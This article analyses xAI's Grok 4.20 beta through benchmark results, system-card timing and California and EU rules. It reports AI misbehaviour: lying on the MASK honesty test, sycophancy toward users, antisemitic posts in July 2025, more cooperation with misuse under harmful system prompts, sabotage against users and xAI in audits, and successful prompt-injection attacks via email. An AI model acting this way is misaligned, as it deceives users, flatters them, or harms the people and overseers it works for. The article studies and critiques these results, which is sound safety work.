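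The fall from 0.43 to 0.27 is large, but its cause is unclear. xAI suggests that better instruction following may have helped. That is surprising, because the test applies some of its pressure to lie through system prompts, so a more obedient model might be expected to lie more. xAI modified MASK without saying how, so its version may include instructions that favour honesty. It gave no result for the multi-agent mode because the test's system prompts interfere with the instructions each sub-agent receives.

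The calibration test measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. xAI sorted the answers into ten equal ranges of confidence, called bins, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. With each bin weighted by its share of the answers, the error is:

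E = √[Σ (nᵦ/N)(cᵦ − aᵦ)²]

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, cᵦ is the average confidence in the bin, and aᵦ is the share of correct answers in it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It averages 95% confidence on 60 of them but gets only 35% of those right. On the other 40, it averages 25% confidence and gets 20% right. Its calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.60² + 0.4 × 0.05²), or about 0.47. If the model lowers its average confidence on the first group to 55% without changing any answers, the error falls to about 0.16. It still gets only 29 questions right, but its confidence is a much better guide to when it might be wrong.

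Grok 4.20's improvement from 0.58 to 0.19 is similar in size and helps anyone deciding whether to check an answer. But a low error doesn't prove that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, since a model that gets 30% of questions right could score perfectly by reporting 30% confidence every time. In multi-agent mode, the error was 0.26, still far below Grok 4's. The agents may have made each other more confident than their accuracy justified, but xAI did not investigate the reason.

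The last two measures concern sycophancy. On the first, in which the user suggests wrong answers, Grok 4.20 gave in less often than Grok 4 in both modes. The second, the contrastive test, uses questions that invite an opinion, taken from real conversations. For example, one copy of a conversation says the user believes aliens are real, and another says the user believes they aren't. xAI counted how often the model's responses to the two copies differed substantially.

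On this test Grok 4.20 scored 0.35 and Grok 4 scored 0.36, so the model still adjusted its response to the user in about a third of cases. With 1,000 pairs of conversations, chance would typically move each rate by 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show a change. The two tests are compatible, because a model may learn to stick to established facts and still shift towards the user's view when a question has no agreed answer. In a separate automated audit, Grok 4.20 validated users' persistent delusions at a rate of 0.02, down from 0.04 for Grok 4 and 0.08 for Grok 4.1. xAI credited the drop to its training against sycophancy.

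All these figures come from xAI, which gave no error margins. The results span nine months of development, from the release of Grok 4 in July 2025 to the system card in April 2026. They don't separate progress made before the beta opened from progress made during it.

### The first beta and the 0309 version on Arena

The best public comparison of two versions of the beta comes from Arena, which turns its visitors' votes into chess-style ratings. The difference between two ratings indicates how often the higher-rated version is expected to win.

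Arena added "grok-4.20-beta1" to its leaderboard on 25 February and a reasoning model dated 0309 on 16 March, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which has no entry for Beta 2. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from March, gives ratings for both models with 95% error margins.

| Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, first beta | 1492 ± 7 | about 7,400 |
| Grok 4.20, version 0309 with reasoning | 1481 ± 9 | about 4,500 |
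| Grok 4.1 with reasoning | 1472 ± 4 | about 44,000 |

The later version was rated 11 points lower. If its rating is Rₗ and the first beta's is Rₑ, the expected share of wins for the later version is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₑ − Rₗ)/400))

This gives 48.4%. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the difference between them has a margin of √(7² + 9²), or about 11 points, so the later version's true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 50%. Voters may have slightly preferred the first beta or had no preference, but a clear preference for the later version is very unlikely.

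That result is disappointing for a model that was supposed to improve every week, but it doesn't directly test the weekly updates. The first beta appeared on Arena two weeks before the API opened, so xAI must have given the site separate access. xAI may have used different instructions or reasoning settings there, and CodeSOTA marks only the later version as a "thinking" model. Arena also displays answers on its own site, so the result couldn't have reflected any fixes to the software in xAI's app.

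The ratings also suggest that Grok 4.20 was only a small step up from Grok 4.1 in everyday chat. They suggest the first beta would win about 53% of comparisons with Grok 4.1. The 0309 version's nine-point lead is within the margin of error, so these votes don't establish that people preferred it to Grok 4.1, which xAI had released four months earlier. The large gain on IFBench is consistent with this, because voters may care less about strict constraints than about style or content.

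The order had not changed by 8 April. *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, put the first beta fourth, the 0309 reasoning version seventh and the multi-agent version ninth. Ranks can make small differences look large, and they are easy to mix up. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) lists the reasoning version as both seventh and eleventh for text.

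AIgazine reported that the first beta led Arena's separate comparison of models that search the web. Its rating was 1231 ± 9, ahead of a Claude model on 1219 ± 11, though these margins overlap too. With Arena's adjustment for writing style switched off, the beta came second.

### A second version dated 0309

One update to Grok 4.20 does have test scores from before and after it. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* dates the release of a second version to 7 April, the same date as the system card. This listing suggests that developers did receive a later version of Grok 4.20, even though the model names in xAI's API stayed at 0309 and xAI's release notes have no entry for it.

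LLMBase's pages *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* and *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* reproduce the company's results. The hallucination rates in the last row come directly from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | 0309 | 0309 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 48.5 | 49.3 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.0% | 32.2% |
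| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.7% | 45.6% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer support) | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (work in a command line) | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 22% | 17% |

Scores rose on three of the seven individual tests between the first and last rows and fell on four. Most of these changes are too small to interpret. IFBench, for example, has 300 prompts, so a score near 82% has a typical chance error of about two percentage points, which is more than the 1.7-point drop.

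The lower hallucination rate is harder to explain by chance. No model on Artificial Analysis' page answered more than 57% of the questions correctly, so each version of Grok must have failed to answer correctly at least 2,580 of the 6,000 questions. With that many cases, chance would typically change the difference between the two rates by only about one percentage point, and the observed difference is five. The second version was therefore more likely to decline, or to give a partly correct answer, when it didn't have the right one.

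The cause could be new weights, or the old weights with new settings. The second version may be the model developers received when xAI dropped "beta" from the API names, in which case xAI changed more than the label. If requests for the same dated name led to different models before and after the renaming, the name was less fixed than xAI promises in its documentation.

This update shows that xAI could change Grok 4.20's behavior during the spring without publishing a note, and that a real change may improve one thing while barely changing the overall score. By comparison, Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the same index at the end of April. The Grok 4.20 update came five weeks after Beta 2, so it can't show what Beta 2 did.

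### A test that would isolate Beta 2

No published test compares Beta 2 with the version just before it. A proper test would give both checkpoints the same prompts, with the same system prompt, tools and reasoning settings. Graders would score the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

The prompts would have to cover all five claimed improvements, from following rules throughout a conversation to giving answers with several images. Testers should run some requests twice, with a tool switched on and then off, to catch the model falsely claiming or denying an ability.

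Blind grading also needs the answers to appear in random order. Arena found that voters in one kind of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and had to correct its ratings. If graders always saw Beta 2 on the left, some of its apparent improvement might come from its position.

Testers also need enough prompts. If the old checkpoint met every constraint in 60% of prompts and the new one in 65%, they would need about 1,500 prompts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if they compared the two checkpoints prompt by prompt, since some prompts are hard for any model.

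Testing old and new weights with the same system prompt isolates the effect of the weights, but users received whatever combination of changes xAI shipped. xAI could separate the causes by testing both sets of weights with both the old and new system prompts. Suppose the old weights pass 60% of the test prompts with the old system prompt and 66% with the new one, while the new weights pass 62% and 69%. In this hypothetical case, the new system prompt added six or seven points and the new weights added two or three. Comparing the old and new app in the same way would show the effect of software fixes.

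Only xAI can run this test now, provided it kept the old checkpoint and instructions.

### "An order of magnitude smarter and faster"

Musk forecast an order-of-magnitude gain, or roughly tenfold, over Grok 4 by the end of the beta. Published comparisons with Grok 4 are therefore relevant, even though they don't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. xAI never announced an end date for the beta, but the system card and the second 0309 version, both from 7 April, came near its end.

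Speed is hard to judge because it depends on both the model and xAI's servers. In the post that Kuzevska quoted, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.20 at 265 tokens per second in March and called it the fastest model of its intelligence. For that to be a tenfold gain, Grok 4 would have had to produce only about 26 tokens per second. Producing tokens faster also doesn't guarantee a faster answer, since a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

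The index used to measure "smarter" rose from 42 to 48 or 49, or by about a sixth. That comparison is a little unfair to Musk, because most of the scores behind the index are percentages and can't grow tenfold from where Grok 4 started. A more generous reading is that Grok 4.20 should make a tenth as many mistakes. Its failure rate on IFBench fell from 46.3% to 17.1%, a factor of 2.7. Calibration error fell by a factor of three and dishonesty on MASK by a factor of 1.6, while sycophancy on the contrastive test hardly changed. Some of these improvements are substantial for nine months' work, but none is close to tenfold.

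## Safety testing of a model that keeps changing

A safety result applies to the checkpoint, system prompt and tools that the tester used, and an update to any of them can make it outdated. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports separate results for the API and web versions of Grok 4. One test uses questions about practical problems in virology lab work to gauge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The API version answered 60% of the questions correctly and the web version 71%. xAI gave no reason for the gap, but both versions were called Grok 4, so the most likely causes are the instructions and tools given to the model.

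A company that updates a chatbot every week has to decide which tests to repeat each time. Repeating all of them may take longer than making the update did, but without any retesting, the company's published results soon describe a version no longer in use.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

xAI had already learned what a quick change outside the model can do. On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

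xAI published a longer explanation on 12 July. It blamed an update to the code that passes posts and instructions to Grok on X, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions, which stayed in use for about 16 hours. Besides the line about not being afraid to offend people, they included one telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When that post was extremist, so was the reply.

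Willison quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that instructions alone could do this because a small prompt edit can't push other companies' models into racism. Bicking was responding to an earlier theory about a different line in the prompt, but his objection also applies to xAI's account. He and xAI could both be right, since the instructions may have triggered behaviour that better training would have prevented.

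The two explanations require different tests. If the instructions were at fault, xAI needs to test the whole product with each new prompt before release. If the weights made the model too compliant, xAI also needs to test harmful prompts it never intends to use, because a developer may write one on purpose or an engineer may restore one by accident.

The July posts weren't the first such failure. Edser recalled in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* that Grok had earlier kept bringing up South African racial politics. xAI blamed this on an unauthorised change that told Grok how to respond on a political topic.

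### Which tests to repeat

Some of Grok's safeguards have been in its system prompt, so a prompt edit can remove one without any training. For Grok 4, xAI's main protection against lying and political bias was instructions to avoid them. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed passage that xAI added to the start of the API's system prompt to remind the model of its safety policy. For Grok 4.1, xAI trained the model itself to be more honest and tested it with the same system prompt that users would get.

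A jailbreak is a message written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. New tools mainly increase the danger of prompt injection, because they give the model more outside text to read and more ways to act on it.

The pairings below follow from what each part of the product does. xAI's safety framework has no list of this kind.

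| Update | Tests worth repeating |
|---|---|
| New weights | Refusals, jailbreaks, honesty, sycophancy and misuse; dangerous knowledge and skills if training may have added any |
| System prompt | Refusals, jailbreaks, honesty and political bias |
| New or changed tool | Prompt injection, misuse by agents, and dangerous skills that the tool could improve |
| More agents or more reasoning | Jailbreaks, sycophancy and dangerous skills |
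| Input filter | Harmful requests that it misses and harmless ones that it blocks |
| App display | A quick check that refusals and warnings still appear |

New weights need the widest testing because training for one purpose can have side effects. Training on images raised Grok 4.20's score on interpreting figures from biology papers to 66%, up from 29% for Grok 4. That ability helps students, but it could also help someone trying to follow a dangerous protocol. A new system prompt is much less likely to add knowledge.

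Much of this testing is quick to repeat. xAI's refusal test consists of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and another model grades the answers, so xAI could run it on every update. Even a small sample is informative, because a model that refuses all of 300 representative harmful requests probably has a true failure rate below 1%. Tests by outside experts take longer, so a company could run them only after larger changes or every few months.

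A small update deserves more attention when the previous result was close to a limit. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) set two limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, the honesty test. Grok 4.1 with reasoning lied in 49% of cases. MASK has 1,000 questions, so chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.6 percentage points. A minor side effect of training could also have put the next checkpoint over the limit. Grok 4.20 was much further below the limit, at 27%.

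A limit also helps only if the company follows it. In August 2025 xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the risk was low because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the policy xAI had published that same month.

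### When xAI published its safety documents

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises a detailed model card for each frontier (most advanced) model, but not for each update. The cards have appeared at very different times.

| Model | Release | Date of card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
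| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

Eight days after Grok 4 came out, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised xAI for releasing it without a model card. xAI last updated the Grok 4 card on 20 August, so it may have published a first version somewhat earlier. The Grok 4.1 card came out on the day of the announcement, but some users had been getting preliminary builds since 1 November, 16 days before.

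The Grok 4.20 card took the longest. For seven weeks, people used checkpoints for which xAI had published no safety results. In the card, xAI reports mainly on the "final deployed checkpoint" and gives no results for the first beta or Beta 2. It may still have tested both before release, since it says it evaluated the model's safety throughout training.

It is also unclear which checkpoint the card describes, as the card gives no dated version name. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, attributes xAI's figures to "near-final checkpoints".

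Parts of the card's text seem to be older than its date. The card lists Grok 4.20 as available only in the web and phone apps, although xAI had opened the API on 10 March. It also says the model does worse than human experts on a set of genetic cloning problems, but the table beside that sentence gives the model 67% and the experts 60%. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was correct because that model had scored 46%. xAI probably reused the wording without checking it against the new result.

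xAI asked the outside evaluators, who had an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, to test its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and to look for deception and scheming. The card includes neither their names nor their findings. Their work may have helped xAI improve the model, but it can't confirm that the final checkpoint behaved as xAI reported.

xAI published its later cards sooner. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came six days after the American launch but on the date that xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives for the model's arrival on the EU market. The card for Grok 4.6 carries the date of the launch, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the same day.

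This speed has come with errors, though. Five days after that launch, xAI corrected the results of four tests in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), including those on self-harm and honesty. The 20 July revision of the Grok 4.5 card seems to have added an error. It gives Grok 4.5 and a competitor 38.4% and 40.7% on a web research test, the same scores they got on an unrelated database test. Six days earlier, both models had scored about 85% on the research test.

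The Grok 4.6 card has a dated list of corrections. A similar list would suit a model with weekly updates. Each entry could name the new checkpoint, the tests xAI repeated and any results that changed.

### More obedient, including to harmful instructions

An automated audit shows the clearest trade-off in the Grok 4.20 card. xAI's staff wrote short starting scenarios, and a testing program developed them into detailed situations that pressured the model to misbehave. xAI then reported how often the model misbehaved. In the table, "agentic" means the model could act through tools, and lower figures are better on the three misuse measures.

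| Audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20, single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cooperation with misuse, agentic | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, with an overriding system prompt | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sabotage against the user | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Sabotage against xAI | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 helped with misuse less than half as often as Grok 4.1. As an agent, it did so about as often as Grok 4, but its rate rose from 0.18 to 0.32 when the system prompt encouraged misuse. Such prompts made no difference to Grok 4 and slightly lowered Grok 4.1's rate. xAI calls the increase a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better.

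The card doesn't give the number of scenarios. With 100 scenarios per model, the rise from Grok 4.1's 0.20 to 0.32 would be about twice the typical chance error, so luck could only just explain it. With several hundred, luck would be a poor explanation. xAI treats the increase as real.

The sabotage results are harder to judge. xAI placed the model in situations where its operator was doing something highly unethical, such as deliberately flooding a village, and recorded whether it acted against the operator without being asked. A low rate means that people can control the model more easily, but it may also mean that the model goes along with bad plans more often. Greater obedience could explain both the drop in sabotage and the rise in misuse under harmful prompts, though xAI links it only to the rise in misuse.

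The misuse result matters most to people who build on the API, because they write their own system prompts, whereas xAI writes the one used in the app. Developers could do this with Grok 4.20 from 10 March, four weeks before xAI published the card. Opening the API gave many more people a way to exploit this weakness, so wider access can be a reason to repeat a test even when the model hasn't changed.

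The card doesn't show whether Beta 2 contributed to the problem. xAI listed better instruction following first among that update's improvements, so the audit with overriding prompts would have been an obvious test to run beforehand. OpenAI had learned a similar lesson from its GPT-4o update in 2025.

Two other results look worse than those of earlier models. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 complied at a rate of 0.30, up from 0.14 for both Grok 4 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded at a rate of 0.33, up from 0.02 for Grok 4 and 0.05 for Grok 4.1. This could put people at risk if they let the model read their email, since emails can contain such attacks.

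xAI doesn't print the older scores next to the new ones, and the conditions may have differed. Grok 4's scores included a system prompt that set out the refusal policy and warned against attacks. If xAI left such a prompt out when it tested Grok 4.20, part of the increase comes from the test. xAI's figures have changed for reasons like this before. While testing Grok 4.1, it found that its earlier refusal scores covered only the English requests, so it warned readers not to compare them with the new ones.

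In chat, Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests, even with a jailbreak. But the card has no misuse audit, AgentHarm score or AgentDojo score for the multi-agent mode, the feature that xAI promoted most. That mode might be safer, because a leader agent could catch a sub-agent that has followed hidden instructions, or riskier, because several agents reading several web pages could give an attacker more chances. xAI could find out by running the same tests in that mode.

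### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, seven weeks before the beta opened. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The card does not give the number of calculations used to train Grok 4.20, but xAI says its framework, which covers Grok, complies with the Act.

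Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A model card can serve as the report. The largest developers must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks.

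The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Grok's antisemitic posts would fall well below that threshold, so a company could fully meet this duty and still release an update that harms people in other ways.

SB 53 has no special rule for betas, but it excludes releases to outsiders mainly for developing or evaluating the model. On one reading, this exclusion covers the Grok 4.20 beta, since Musk asked for critical feedback and xAI was still changing the model. The duty to report would then have begun when the testing phase ended, which may have been around the date of the card. On the other reading, xAI deployed a new model on 17 February, when subscribers began using it for everyday work, and the report was due that day. The second reading seems more natural for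 a product that people paid for, but the Act's wording gives the first some support. The state's attorney general, who enforces the Act, would have to decide between them.

The Act doesn't define "substantially modified" and requires the largest developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been. The closest passage in xAI's framework is a plan to share benchmark results "upon new major releases", a term it doesn't define. Fixing the way the app displays formulas plainly wouldn't be a substantial modification, and a new checkpoint that follows instructions slightly better probably wouldn't be either. But seven small updates can add up to a substantial one, and the Act has no rule for assessing their combined effect.

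Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security in July 2025. The company answered "no" to a question about the code in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), but that answer concerns commitments on copyright, which are in another chapter.

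Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess a model's most serious risks before placing it on the market and to send a report to the EU's AI Office. They update the report if they have reason to think that a change has seriously weakened their case for the model's safety. The code's examples of such changes include further post-training and access to new tools. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Minor updates that leave the safety case intact don't require a new report, but companies also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

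The code is more specific than SB 53 about modified models, but it can still be read in two ways when applied to a weekly beta. The AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A strict reader would conclude that a paid public beta is already on the market and that xAI owed the AI Office a report as soon as Europeans could use it. A more lenient reader could agree but argue that no single weekly change was large enough to require another report.

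Outsiders can't settle this from the system card's date, because reports under the code go to the AI Office and xAI may have sent one earlier. The European Commission was also not due to gain the power to fine providers of such models until 2 August 2026, after the beta.

xAI's later documents show how it treats a larger change. On the day it released Grok 4.6, it updated its EU summary of training data and described the model as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. The summary also mentions that the company keeps refining the model on new data, but it doesn't say how often the refined versions reach users. A reader can identify the update called Grok 4.6, but not any that came after it under the same name.

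### Why frequent updates can make a model safer

Delaying an update also has risks. Once xAI knows that a model gives in too easily to harmful system prompts, people can keep exploiting the fault until an update fixes it. New jailbreaks also appear all the time, so an unchanged model can become easier to attack. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI used a growing set of jailbreaks and said it would patch the remaining failures as new techniques emerged.

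xAI makes a similar argument in its framework. Because Grok answers people publicly on X, the company can watch for problems and respond quickly, which it says speeds up both finding and reducing risks. July 2025 supports this in part. Users exposed the fault within hours, and xAI removed the instructions the same day. They were also the people who had to read the posts.

A dated API version also keeps any weaknesses in its weights. xAI can improve the input filter around it, but a fix that needs new weights won't reach developers who stay with that version.

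Small updates are also easier to investigate. If Grok becomes more willing to help with fraud after a week in which xAI changed one thing, the cause is fairly clear. If the same problem appears after three months of combined changes, engineers may have dozens of possible causes to check.

Whether frequent updates reduce harm overall depends on how likely each one is to introduce a new fault. Suppose 2% of updates introduce a serious fault that lasts until the next update. Users would then be exposed for about one week a year on average, whether updates are weekly (52 × 0.02 × 1 week) or quarterly (4 × 0.02 × 13 weeks). Weekly updates would introduce more faults, but each would last a shorter time.

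Weekly updates expose users to serious faults for less time if a small change is less likely to cause one than a large change, which seems reasonable. That advantage can disappear if the shorter schedule leads a company to skip tests that would have caught the fault. If 4% of weekly updates introduced a serious fault, users would be exposed for about two weeks a year, twice as long as with well-tested quarterly updates.
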